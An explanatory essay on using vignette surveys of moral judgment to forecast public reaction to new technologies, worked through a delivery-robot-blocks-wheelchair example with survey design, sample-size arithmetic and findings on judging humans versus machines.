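# Using surveys of moral judgment to predict how the public will judge a new technology

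## What a survey before launch is meant to predict

Before releasing a technology, such as a driverless car or an AI that decides criminal sentences, some companies and public bodies survey people about its ethics. They describe something the technology might do, ask a sample of people how wrong, blameworthy or acceptable that would be, and use the answers to predict how the wider public will judge it. The prediction doesn't cover whether the public's judgment will be right.

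Suppose a firm is about to put food delivery robots on a city's pavements and wants to know how people will judge it if one of them blocks a wheelchair user. The firm writes a short description, or *vignette*, in which a robot stalls on the ramp between the pavement and the road, and a woman in a wheelchair has to wait in the traffic lane until it moves. Several hundred residents read the vignette, and each forms a *moral judgment*, a verdict that an act is right or wrong or that someone deserves blame for it. Each resident then ticks a number to show how acceptable they find it, which is called an *acceptability rating*. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports such ratings from 589 people in the United States for 100 uses and treatments of AI, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

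The robot scenario is realistic. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study of robots and people with mobility disabilities, cites a case in which a delivery robot blocked a dropped kerb and kept a wheelchair user from getting out of the street. In a similar incident on 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter through West Hollywood when a Serve Robotics delivery robot kept swerving into his path and then braked, and the scooter hit it. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks. Much of the anger was directed at Serve, which admitted that its software for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way had instead put the robot in his way. On Chaney's own account, a comment with more than 7,300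 likes attacked corporations for making money on pavements that taxpayers pay for. But many viewers blamed Chaney. Under a local television station's post, comments that he had hit the robot on purpose or wanted a payout collected well over a thousand likes each, and he also received death threats.

A firm that had tested the wheelchair vignette in advance could still have misread the reaction, even though the vignette roughly matched the real incident. The vignette presents it as a fact that the robot blocked the woman, whereas Chaney's viewers argued about who had blocked whom. This is a problem of *external validity*, which *Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman, McGraw and colleagues, 2014) defines as how well a study's results generalise to other situations and explain them.

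A narrower problem is *hypothetical bias*, in which people say one thing about an imagined case and say or do another in a real one. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) gives several reasons to expect it. A short text simplifies the situation, and respondents face none of the consequences of a real decision and have often never faced anything like it. Some also give whatever answer makes them look decent, and some barely read the text. In the paper's own comparison with real hiring decisions in Germany, the survey answers were poor predictors. Few people would probably tick a box to say they were on the robot's side against a disabled man, but thousands online liked a comment that said so in almost those words.

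### Where the practice came from

The basic instrument is the *factorial survey*, which Peter Rossi and other sociologists began using in the 1970s. It varies several features of a vignette at random to measure how much each one changes the judgment. Forster and Neugebauer point out that its inventors wanted to measure attitudes and norms, and that researchers began using it to predict behaviour later. They cite a review of 441 factorial survey experiments published between 1982 and 2018, of which 45% were meant to approximate what people would actually do, with a marked rise after 2010.

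Since the early 1970s, market researchers have used what is now called the *conjoint experiment* to predict behaviour. They ask people to rate or choose between products with randomly varied attributes, then use the answers to estimate what customers will buy and how much they will pay for each feature.

The questions about wrongness and blame come more from moral psychology, which took many of its scenarios from philosophy. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who must choose between running over five workers and steering into one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the version in which a bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge. Both used the reader's reaction as a step in an argument to test principles. Psychologists then used the same stories in experiments. Bauman and colleagues counted at least 136 behavioural science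 papers from 2000 on that discussed trolley problems, 65 of them with original studies.

Some psychologists have doubted that trolley cases show how people make moral judgments in real life, and their criteria are useful to anyone writing scenarios about robots. A scenario has experimental realism if participants take it seriously, mundane realism if its events resemble those of everyday life, and psychological realism if people think about it as they would think about the real thing. Trolley cases do poorly on all three. When the psychologists surveyed undergraduates, 63% reported laughing at least a little at the footbridge version, and 33% at a version in which the bystander only flips a switch.

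A blocked ramp has far more mundane realism, since such things happen. It is less certain that respondents will take it seriously. ABC7's *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots* reports that Serve's robots have googly eyes and individual names, and a respondent may find the whole situation slightly comic. It is unclear whether that spoils the forecast, because some of the people who watch a real video will find it comic too.

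### Judgment, use and backlash

A firm that asks "how people will react" may want to predict how onlookers will judge an act they hear about, whether people will use the product, or whether disapproval will lead to protest, lawsuits or regulation. A survey that predicts judgment well can still predict the other two badly.

Judgment is the easiest to predict because the survey closely resembles what it is meant to predict. Someone reading a vignette and someone reading a news story both only have to form an opinion about a described act that happened to somebody else. Schneider, Billah and Fitter, in *To Smile or Not to Smile?*, ran an online survey of this general kind for delivery robots, comparing reactions to an expressive model called Dax with reactions to the more common Starship. If the wording is fair and the sample is decent, there is no obvious reason such a survey should be hopeless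 at predicting opinions.

Use depends on other things, such as price, hunger, habit and whether the restaurant offers a human courier instead. Someone can think the blocked ramp is disgraceful and still order from a robot. Even asking people directly what they intend to do would only partly help, because Forster and Neugebauer note that people often fail to act on their intentions, either because they lack control over the situation or because they cannot foresee what they will do in it.

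The users and the onlookers may also be different people. The standard models of technology acceptance start from how useful and easy to use a person finds a product, and whether that person intends to use it. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models*, Abrams, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2021) argued that these models do not suit someone who meets a delivery robot in the street, and proposed a separate concept of "Existence Acceptance". Researchers call such people "incidentally co-present persons", a term that *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* uses in arguing that designers should treat non-users as stakeholders. A survey of customers would miss people like the woman on the ramp, and a survey of pedestrians would do little to predict sales.

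*Backlash* here means organised or widely shared public condemnation that harms whoever released the technology. It is the hardest of these outcomes to forecast from ratings, largely because it can begin with very few people. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) describes Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old in Philadelphia who regularly stood in front of the robots she met. One person can also file a lawsuit, however the public rates delivery robots on average. *Robot delivery gone wrong* (FOX 10 Phoenix, 2026) covers a suit for product liability and negligence by a parking attendant at Arizona State University, who alleges that a Starship robot backed into her and knocked her down.

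Officials and committees shape regulation, through processes that differ from place to place. *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots* (Carey, 2021) reports that councillors banned the machines from pavements and cycle lanes after the city's accessibility advisory committee asked for restrictions. In early 2026 the council in Glendale, near Los Angeles, voted 3-2 to pause food delivery robots. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reports that one member had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp, while the mayor called a moratorium "a knee-jerk reaction". One changed vote would have reversed the result, even if public opinion had stayed the same. That August, Culver City, in the same county, approved a one-year pilot (Culver City Crossroads, *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots*, 2026).

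It can even be hard to tell whether a forecast of regulation came true. The trade magazine reported that the Glendale council had approved a moratorium. Butcher, in *Delivery Robots Halted in the City*, wrote that the council had voted to "bring back" a moratorium, and ABC7 described a draft that had not yet passed. A firm that wants to check its forecasts should decide beforehand which of these would count as regulation.

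Disapproval sometimes leads directly to a rule. Daniel La Spata, a Chicago alderman, asked residents of his ward about expanding robot deliveries there. In La Spata (2026), *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*, he announced that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion, and that he would allow none beyond one company's existing pilot area. Block Club Chicago's *Why Many Chicagoans Are Saying No To More Delivery Robots* reports that almost 500 people answered the online questionnaire from his office. People who answer such a questionnaire are likely to feel strongly, so the figure is a poor estimate of opinion in the ward, though it was a very good guide to what La Spata would do.

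### From scenario to event

The firm needs an assumption for each step in its reasoning, from a scenario to individual ratings, from the ratings to an average, from the average to a forecast, and from the forecast to an event in the world.

The firm assumes that the rating people give after reading a three-sentence scenario matches the judgment they would make of the real incident. How well the two match depends partly on how realistic the scenario is and how honestly and attentively people answer.

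When the firm averages its ratings, it assumes that its sample resembles the public it cares about and that one number describes that public adequately. The second assumption is easy to overlook. Eriksson and colleagues offer their ratings as a tool for anticipating public resistance, and the average ratings in their study ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. Yet only 36.7% of the variance in individual judgments reflected systematic differences between applications. The rest came from differences between raters and from noise. A mean of 4 can come from a mostly indifferent public or from one split between 1s and 7s, and those two publics would behave very differently once a video appeared. Few respondents in a sample that mirrors the general population will use a wheelchair, so the people with the most at stake have little effect on the average.

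To forecast the public's reaction from an average rating, the firm has to assume how people with a given score will behave. An average of 2.5 out of 7 might mean that people will grumble, or that they will ring a councillor. To tell which, the firm needs earlier cases in which somebody recorded both the ratings and the reaction. Without them, it is guessing at a threshold. It also has to assume that opinion won't change between the survey and the launch.

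Finally, the firm assumes that the event described in its survey is the one that will happen, and that the public will hear about it in roughly the form respondents read. On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot went through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter, and two days later a robot from another company, Coco Robotics, hit a second shelter. A survey about wheelchairs would not have helped a firm predict how the public would judge these crashes. Developers struggle to predict such failures because, as a roboticist says in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, "There are millions of things that can go wrong and will go wrong."

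Opposition can also arise without an incident. In November 2026 a Vancouver councillor put forward a motion to drop the city's robot delivery pilot. Maloney (2026), in *Restoring Vancouver’s Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City*, objected to the privatisation of public space, barriers to accessibility and the effect on local jobs. Only the accessibility objection has much to do with a blocked ramp. The motion also cited a mandate from a recent election, and an election can change what a council will tolerate even if nobody has changed their mind about robots.

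A firm can improve the early steps itself by rewriting a slanted vignette, recruiting more wheelchair users, and looking at the spread of answers as well as the mean. It has to look outside its own survey to learn how a given score relates to complaints or council votes, and nobody will have foreseen some of the accidents.

### Predicting a judgment and justifying an act

Suppose most residents surveyed say that blocked ramps are acceptable because they are rare and the robots are useful. Has the firm learned that the blocked ramps are acceptable?

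A survey showing that most residents accept a delivery robot making a woman in a wheelchair wait for a ramp tells the firm about the residents' opinions. Whether the firm wrongs her depends on what happens to her, what the firm could have done to prevent it and what it owed her. Most respondents will never need the ramp, so they are approving of a burden that falls on someone else. They may also have the facts wrong, or might have answered differently if the vignette had described her wait in more detail, though the wording would not change whether the act was wrong. Likewise, the opposition of 83.7% of respondents in a Chicago ward does not show that delivery robots are immoral.

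Bauman and colleagues similarly note that many moral philosophers want to determine the right way to act, while most moral psychologists want to understand how people think, feel and behave in moral situations. A survey before launch is moral psychology in this sense. To conclude that something is permissible because most people accept it, the firm would also have to assume that whatever most people accept is permissible, and hardly anyone believes that when the majority accepts something done to them.

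Public judgment matters even if it can be mistaken. The people who share a pavement with the robots did not ask for them, did not agree to any terms and cannot easily avoid them. If most of them object, they have a complaint about being overruled even if every robot behaves perfectly. After the bus shelter crashes, La Spata asked, in remarks reported by Government Technology, "What does the city gain? What do our residents gain?" Those questions are about legitimacy, meaning who is entitled to impose a technology on a place and on what grounds. Public judgment also matters for a practical reason. If people will not accept a technology, they will not get its benefits, however sound the case for it.

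The reply seems right, but it only gives a firm or a council reason to take public objections seriously when deciding whether and how to go ahead. It doesn't mean that people who walk can settle whether anyone has wronged the woman on the ramp just because they outnumber her. After his collision, Chaney asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. The company could not have learned from an acceptability rating whether it owed him one, though it might have learned from a decent survey how the public would judge a refusal.

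## How to write the scenarios and measure the judgments

A firm that wants to know how a city's residents will judge its delivery robots can start by listing what could go wrong, such as a robot blocking a ramp, hitting a mobility scooter or smashing a bus shelter. The firm will find most of these incidents in complaints to the council, insurance claims and news about competitors. Wheelchair users will probably add some that the engineers haven't thought of. The firm then writes scenarios for several of the incidents, because the answers to a single scenario may depend on an odd detail in it.

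Next the firm chooses which features of each incident to vary. For the blocked ramp, it might vary who is making the delivery (a robot or a human courier), what happens to the woman in the wheelchair (a delay or an injury) and what the company does afterwards (prompt disclosure or silence). Two versions of each feature give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 vignettes, and the firm assigns respondents to them at random. Each additional two-version feature doubles the number, so five features would need 32 vignettes. Disclosure is worth varying because the firm controls it, and injury because the firm can't rule it out. The firm might also add a version in which witnesses disagree about who blocked whom, since viewers of Mark Chaney's collision argued about that.

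### Matching the texts

The ramp vignette could read like this, with each respondent seeing one option from each pair of brackets:

> A delivery [robot / courier] carrying a restaurant order stops on the ramp between the pavement and the road while new directions load. A woman in a wheelchair has to wait in the traffic lane for two minutes until the ramp is clear. [She gets to the pavement unhurt but misses her bus. / A passing car hits her wheelchair and she breaks her wrist.] [The delivery company reports the incident to the city that day and publishes an account of it. / The delivery company makes no report and no public statement.]

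The robot and courier versions differ by one word, so any difference in their ratings comes from that word or from chance. Published studies do not always match their versions this closely. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reprints a mining version of the trolley problem in which the human is "a repairman" and the machine is "an advanced, state-of-the-art repair robot". Some readers may expect more of that robot because it is called advanced, rather than because it is a robot.

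Even a one-word change alters what readers imagine. Many will assume that the courier saw the woman and could have stepped aside, but fewer will assume this of the robot. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychology of such verdicts, Malle (2021) points out that participants infer thoughts and motives that the researchers neither mentioned nor intended. Readers of a news story will make the same inferences, so a firm that only wants a forecast doesn't need to prevent them. A firm that wants to know why people judge the robot differently should state in the scenario whether the robot or courier had noticed her.

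### What to ask

"How wrong was it for the robot to stop on the ramp?" is a poor question because people mostly call an act wrong when somebody did it on purpose. Malle checked 100 random uses of "morally wrong" in a large collection of American English and found only one that arguably referred to something unintentional. When a question doesn't fit the story, respondents tend to answer a different one, and here they would probably rate blame.

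Blame suits accidents better, because people assigning blame consider whether someone could and should have prevented the outcome. Acceptability is closer to a question about what the rules should allow, so it suits the question of whether the company should run robots on that pavement at all. Trust is about how a respondent expects the robot or the company to behave next time, and willingness to use is about what the respondent will do. A resident could blame nobody for the wait, still find robots on narrow pavements unacceptable, trust the company because it reported the incident, and never order from it because of the delivery fee.

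These answers do differ in practice. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 195 undergraduates read a trolley story about either a railway worker or an AI program. On 100-point scales, they blamed the AI more (44 against 32) and gave it a lower morality rating (53 against 62), but their ratings of wrongness and permissibility did not differ significantly. This suggests that the choice of question matters, but with fewer than 100 students per agent, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of several points in wrongness or permissibility.

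However, Malle reports that O'Hara and colleagues found very similar ratings whether they asked how wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy various violations were. He suspects the differences didn't show up because people had to put every answer on a scale and judge acts that had already happened. Either way, a firm can't assume that five questions will get five distinct answers, and it should choose the questions that bear on its decision.

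The question also has to specify who or what it is about. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) suggests that respondents who blame a self-driving car may mean that the company or its chief executive deserves punishment, or only that the car caused the crash. Separate questions about the robot and the company would help. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compares blame for humans, AI systems and corporations, treating corporations as a middle case. A firm could borrow that design by adding a version of the scenario that attributes the decision to the company. Much of the anger over Chaney's collision was directed at Serve, so the question about the company may be more useful.

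The way people are asked to answer can also change their judgments. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked people to compare cancer programmes that saved more lives with programmes that spared patients unpleasant symptoms. Some participants rated the programmes or chose between them. Others did a matching task, in which they filled in the survival figure that would make two programmes equally ethical. Survival counted for more in the matching task, presumably because the task made people think about the number.

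A firm that asks how much safer than couriers its robots must be before people would accept them may therefore overestimate how much the public will care about safety statistics. People who read about an accident in the news aren't asked to name a required level of safety. Forced choices between two bad outcomes have other problems, which critics of the Moral Machine, a huge online survey about driverless cars, have raised. The natural default for forecasting public reaction is to ask people simply to rate one described event.

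### Asking for reasons

A few open questions are worth adding, because ratings don't show what would change a respondent's mind. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked such questions in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, where 197 people each judged five of ten AI uses. About half judged AI in jobs such as lawyer or primary school teacher, and the rest judged health tools such as a nutrition planner.

For each use, participants said whether someone should develop it and how confident they were. They then completed two sentences, one giving their reason and one giving a condition that would change their answer. Last, they said whether they would use it themselves and how confident they were.

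The yes-or-no answers show why one measure can't replace another. Of the 100 people who judged an AI telemarketer, 63 thought someone should develop it, but only 46 would use it. For an AI primary school teacher, slightly more people would use it (43) than thought someone should develop it (38). These counts are converted from the averages in the paper.

The written answers are more useful for design. Some participants weighed costs and benefits, while others objected to the use itself. One wrote, "Having artificial intelligence try and sell you things is immoral." Objections like this were most common for the teacher, appearing in 30% of answers, and people who raised them were less likely to accept the use. A firm can't do much about these objections by improving the product.

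The switching conditions differed by topic. For the health tools, more people mentioned how well the system worked (53%) than its effects on society (37%). For the jobs, slightly more people mentioned effects on society (45%) than how well the system worked (43%). If many residents wrote that they would accept delivery robots as long as nobody lost a job, the firm would know to vary job losses in its next round of vignettes.

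These are people's guesses about what would change their minds, and they may be wrong. The language model GPT-4o also sorted the 985 answers to each open question. Its agreement with human coders on a sample of 100 ranged from moderate to almost perfect, and was weakest on societal impact, one of the categories a delivery firm would care about most.

The order of the questions is another weakness. Participants wrote down a reason and a possible exception before saying whether they would use the system, and doing that may have changed their answers. The delivery firm should collect all its ratings before asking for reasons.

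### Calculating the effects

Suppose the eight groups gave the mean acceptability ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7. The numbers are invented.

| What happened | Courier | Robot | Robot minus courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, company disclosed | 4.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 |
| Injury, company disclosed | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Delay, company silent | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Injury, company silent | 2.4 | 1.9 | −0.5 |

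The *effect* of a feature is the mean rating of the vignettes that have it minus the mean rating of those that don't. The four injury vignettes average about 2.53 and the four delay vignettes about 4.18, so the effect of injury is −1.65.

The *human-machine gap* is the same calculation for the feature "a robot did it". The robot vignettes average 3.2 and the courier vignettes 3.5, so the gap is −0.3. The outcomes and disclosures can't explain the gap because they are balanced across the two columns.

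The firm may care more about whether disclosure narrows the gap. When the company discloses, the robot averages 3.65 and the courier 3.80, a gap of −0.15. When it stays silent, the averages are 2.75 and 3.20, a gap of −0.45. Subtracting one gap from the other gives a *difference of differences*:

(3.65 − 3.80) − (2.75 − 3.20) = −0.15 + 0.45 = 0.30

So in this example disclosure narrows the gap by 0.3 points, which statisticians call an interaction between the two features. This is separate from the overall effect of disclosure, which raises ratings by 0.75 points on average, including the courier's. If disclosure raised both ratings equally, it would still be worth recommending, but it would not reduce the extra disapproval of robots.

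*Morality on the road* (2025) is a real study with the same structure. Professional philosophers rated everyday driving stories from 1 to 10. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either gets to school on time or misses school after a minor crash. Stopping raised the average rating from 2.87 to 4.67 for the abusive parent (1.80 points) and from 4.59 to 7.77 for the caring parent (3.18 points), a difference of differences of 1.38 points.

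### How many respondents

A rough formula gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n per group = 16 × variance ÷ (difference)²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their mean. The difference is the smallest one the firm wants to detect.

The 16 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of reporting one when there is none. Meeting both requires a true difference about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical amount by which chance throws the estimate off. With n people per group, the squared standard error of a difference between two means is 2 × variance ÷ n. Solving for n gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8² ≈ 15.7, which people round up to 16.

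A standard deviation of 1.7 is a cautious guess. The seven-point questions in *Morality on the road* had standard deviations between 1.17 and 1.71, but they asked about moral principles, and ratings of a robot might spread differently. To detect a human-machine gap of 0.3, the firm needs 16 × 1.7² ÷ 0.3², or about 514 people per group and 1,028 in all. Half of all respondents read about a robot and half about a courier, so the comparison uses everyone's answers, and the firm needs only about 129 readers for each of the eight vignettes.

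Detecting an interaction takes four times as many respondents as detecting a gap of the same size. The gap compares two means, each from half the sample, whereas the interaction is a difference of differences that compares four means, each from a quarter of it. That doubles the standard error, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction of 0.3 would therefore take about 4,112 respondents.

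Even that may be optimistic. If the gap is 0.3 when the company stays silent and disclosure halves it, the interaction is only 0.15, and the firm would need more than 16,000 people. Few firms will pay for that. Those that won't should either drop the question or look for a stronger form of disclosure to test.

Small samples can also make an earlier result look shakier than it is. In the mining experiment, people had blamed humans for diverting the train and robots for failing to. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated it with 200 people and found only a slight, non-significant effect in the same direction. That pattern of blame is an interaction, and if the 200 were split evenly over the four versions of the story, the replication could reliably have detected it only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The replication is therefore weak evidence about whether the original result was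 right.

### One version or both

The firm could survey fewer people by asking every respondent to rate both the robot and the courier. It could then compare each person's two answers, so differences between lenient and harsh people would cancel out. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two answers, the firm would need about 257 people to detect a gap of 0.3, compared with 1,028 if separate groups rated the robot and the courier.

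Seeing both versions of a scenario can change people's answers. Psychologists call seeing both *joint evaluation* and seeing only one *separate evaluation*. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren and Bazerman, 2017) illustrates the difference with job offers. People who see only one offer tend to find $75,000 for everyone more appealing than $85,000 for themselves and $95,000 for similar candidates, but people who see both tend to prefer the one that pays them more.

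Barak-Corren and Bazerman's experiments used trolley problems. When people judge the cases separately, most approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of dropping someone in front of it. Judging the two cases together tended to make people more consistent, with some accepting both acts and others rejecting both. Barak-Corren and Bazerman's explanation is that comparison makes people look for a principle they can state and defend.

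Someone shown the robot and the courier together would notice at once that the scenarios differ only in who acted. Many would probably decide that the same act deserves the same rating, which would shrink the gap between the two ratings. Others might decide that a company should hold machines to a higher standard, which would widen it. The firm can't correct for the effect of showing both scenarios together if it doesn't know which response will be more common.

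The size of the distortion varies a lot. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, people who saw only one charity gave about 60% more on average if it had low overheads than if it was the more effective one. People who saw both gave three times as much to the effective charity. *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a replication of an early experiment on the subject, found a milder distortion. People evaluated two candidates clearly differently when judging them separately and nearly equally when judging them together, but the preference did not reverse.

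Ethical ratings can also depend on whether people see the options separately or together. Lemli and Landy's participants rated the life-saving and symptom-sparing programmes about equally when they saw them one at a time, but rated the life-saving ones as more ethical when they saw them in pairs. *Dirty work, clean hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) is closer to the delivery firm's situation. It studied powerful people who cause harm through someone else, and found that acting indirectly affected judgments when participants evaluated the cases separately but not when they evaluated them together. A company that harms someone through a contractor or a machine might benefit from the same leniency, and a survey that showed direct and indirect harm together would miss it.

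Separate evaluation is usually the right choice for forecasting public reaction, because people who see a video of a robot blocking a ramp don't see a matched video of a courier doing the same. Hidalgo and colleagues took this approach in their main experiments, giving each person only the human or only the machine version, with 150 to 200 people per condition. But if a council will compare accident figures for robots and couriers before it votes, joint evaluation, in which each person sees both versions, may better predict how the councillors will think.

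Many studies compromise by showing each person several vignettes. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, in *The Blame Game*, collected ratings of blame and trust from 206 participants who read 18 traffic vignettes, varying the driver (human or automated) and the severity of the accident. Using several vignettes per person yields many more ratings for the same money, though ten ratings from one person carry less information than ten from different people.

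It also introduces *order effects*, in which an earlier item changes the answer to a later one. Barak-Corren and Bazerman cite several studies in which people found diverting the trolley less permissible just after reading about pushing a man off the footbridge. A respondent who has just read about a broken wrist may judge a missed bus to be less serious than they otherwise would.

The standard precaution is to randomise the order, as *Morality on the road* did with its two stories. Randomising stops the order effect from favouring one vignette over another, but each person's later answers still depend on what came before. A firm that shows several vignettes can check for this by separately analysing each person's first rating, given before they have seen any other vignette.

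### Finding respondents

Most of these studies recruit from online panels, whose members take surveys for small payments. Panels are quick and cheap, but the quality of the answers varies. Lemli and Landy dropped about half the participants in one study, and about a third in another, for failing a comprehension question. They suspect that some answered arbitrarily because the instructions had called the question a warm-up. Including everyone did not substantively change the result of the study that lost half its participants. A firm that needs 1,028 usable answers and expects to lose half would have to recruit more than 2,000 people.

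Attention checks can also exclude people who were paying attention. *Morality on the road* excluded 32 of its 306 respondents because they gave the same number to every item in a set. The paper concedes that uniform answers could reflect firm conviction, and someone who thinks delivery robots should never be on pavements might rate every item 1. It is safer to ask about a fact in the text, such as whether a robot or a courier made the delivery. If more people fail this check in one version than another, excluding them makes the groups differ in more than what they read, so the firm should report results with and without them. Attention checks may also miss bots, because language models can now complete surveys convincingly.

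People who pass every check may still not be typical of the public. Mun and colleagues recruited by age and ethnic group to get a varied sample, but opinion also differed by gender and AI use. Participants who weren't men were about 15 percentage points less likely to say that someone should develop a given AI system, allowing for other characteristics. Acceptance rose with how often people used generative AI. Members of online panels probably use AI more than their neighbours do, so an unadjusted panel will probably make the public look more accepting of AI than it is. The firm can set quotas for such characteristics or weight the answers afterwards if it has reliable figures for the city.

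A nationally representative sample fixes some of this, but a firm launching in one city needs to survey people who live there. It also needs to include more wheelchair users than their share of the population, so that it can report their answers separately. Results from other countries are even weaker evidence. Hidalgo and colleagues warn that their findings, all from people in the United States, may not hold for other cultures or periods. Lemli and Landy say there is almost no cross-cultural research on the reversals they studied.

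Translation adds another source of error, because small differences in wording matter even within one language. Malle notes that survey respondents don't treat "not allowed" and "forbidden" as equivalent, though logically they are. He also lists several meanings of "responsible" in English, including causing something, having a duty and deserving blame. A translator working in a language with separate words for these has to pick one, and a difference between the answers of English and Spanish speakers in Los Angeles might then reflect only that choice. Having a second translator translate the text back into English will catch some of these problems. A firm that can find enough bilingual residents can also randomly assign each of them a language and see whether the answers differ.

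### Pretesting, preregistering and analysing

Before the main survey, the firm should test the vignettes on a small group and ask them to describe in their own words what happened and who was at fault. If half of them think the woman in the wheelchair should have used another ramp, the vignette needs rewriting.

*Morality on the road* shows how a bad scenario can weaken a study. The philosophers it surveyed read the story about the yellow light and another about a man, either kind or resentful towards a stray dog, who drives his mother's cat to an animal hospital. The features and the respondents' own moral leanings together explained about 49% of the variation in ratings of the traffic-light story, but only about 8% for the cat story. The researchers then reran their tests on the traffic-light story alone. A pilot might have exposed the problem before some 300 philosophers read the cat story.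 It would also have provided a measured standard deviation for the sample-size formula.

Dropping a weak scenario after seeing the results is defensible if the researchers say so, as these did, but the choice could favor their hypothesis. Preregistration limits such choices. Before collecting any data, researchers file a dated public plan that states what they will measure and how they will test their hypothesis.

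Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a survey of 1,500 Americans on 12 May 2026, three days before it was due to start. Each of its four groups of 375 considers either autonomous weapons or AI judges, with or without human oversight. The plan lists the main outcomes separately from the secondary ones. One main outcome is the smallest improvement in performance that would win a respondent's support. The survey randomises the order of several blocks of questions, includes an attention check and has respondents explain their decisions.

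The delivery firm needs a plan at least as much. Three features produce seven possible effects: one for each feature, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. Testing each effect on wrongness, blame, acceptability, trust and willingness to use takes 35 tests. Even if none of the features made any difference, the firm could still expect one or two significant results at the usual 5% threshold. It could name the gap in acceptability as its main test and the effect of disclosure on that gap as its second, and label everything else exploratory.

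The firm should look at both the averages and the range of values that fit the data. Suppose 1,028 people had produced the invented ratings in the table. The 95% confidence interval for the human-machine gap would run from about −0.5 to −0.1, so the firm could be fairly sure that people judged the robot more harshly. The interval for how much disclosure narrows the gap would run from about −0.1 to 0.7. Disclosure might do nothing for the gap or might more than close it, and the firm would need a larger survey to find out which.

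## How people judge the same act by a human and by a machine

In the delivery firm's invented ratings, people judged the robot more harshly than the courier in every version of the story, but real ratings are less uniform. Hidalgo and colleagues randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about either a human or a machine in dozens of short scenarios. Which one people judged more harshly depended on what had happened. They tended to be harder on machines after accidents that hurt someone, and often harder on humans when someone was treated unfairly.

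### A grave, a tsunami and a biased recruiter

In one scenario, either a human driver or an autonomous excavator unknowingly digs up a grave on a building site, and human remains are found later. People rated the excavator's action as more harmful and more wrong than the driver's, and they liked the driver more.

In the tsunami scenario, a politician or an algorithm is responsible for a coastal town of 10,000 people and can either save half of them for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. When the agent tried to save everyone and failed, respondents rated the algorithm's decision as more harmful and less moral than the politician's, although they thought the two decisions were equally intentional. When the attempt succeeded, they gave the politician more credit than the algorithm. When the agent chose to save half, they rated the two about equally on harm and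 morality. Versions with a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results.

The book rates wrongness on a scale from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong), with 0.5 as neutral. The failed evacuation is in a cluster of scenarios where the average rating was below 0.5 for the human and above 0.5 for the machine. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see a politician who fails as someone who tried to do the right thing, and an algorithm that fails as a defective system.

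In a third scenario, a university hires a recruiter or an algorithm to evaluate applicants, and an audit finds a bias against Hispanic, African American or Asian applicants. This time people thought the human's actions were more intentional than the algorithm's. When the victims were Hispanic or African American, respondents also rated the human's actions as more harmful and less moral. The differences were small, and wrongness in scenarios like this one was above 0.75. Respondents also preferred not to replace the biased human with a machine, so judging an algorithm less harshly doesn't mean that people want to be assessed by one.

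### Harm and intention

To explain these patterns, Hidalgo and colleagues fitted an equation to more than 27,000 individual responses. It predicts how wrong a person will think an act is (W) from how harmful (H) and how intentional (I) the same person thinks it is, all on scales from 0 to 1. Leaving out a constant, the simpler version of the model has these coefficients:

Machines: W = 0.345H − 0.168I + 0.303HI

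Humans: W = 0.182H − 0.163I + 0.513HI

Harm on its own counts for nearly twice as much when people judge a machine as when they judge a human. The product of harm and intention, which is large only when people see a lot of both, counts for more when they judge a human.

Suppose people rate the harm at 0.8, and their rating of the intention rises from 0.1 (close to a pure accident) to 0.9. The predicted wrongness rises by about 0.20 for a human and 0.06 for a machine. Learning that an act was deliberate should therefore change people's judgment about three times as much for a human as for a machine.

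In an accident, people see little intention, so the model's last term is close to zero. The direct effect of harm then matters most, and it is larger for machines, so the model predicts that people will forgive humans more readily. They did so when a driver or a driverless car swerved to avoid a falling tree and seriously injured a pedestrian, though the result may differ when driver and car share the blame for a mistake. In the unfairness scenarios, people see a lot of harm and attribute more intention to the human than to the machine, so the model predicts that they will judge the human more harshly.

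People judge humans, as well as machines, by outcomes. Perceived harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in how wrong people judged an act to be, for humans as well as for machines, while intention alone explained 2% at most. Hidalgo's statement in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes" is therefore too strong, and the book itself calls the idea a simplification.

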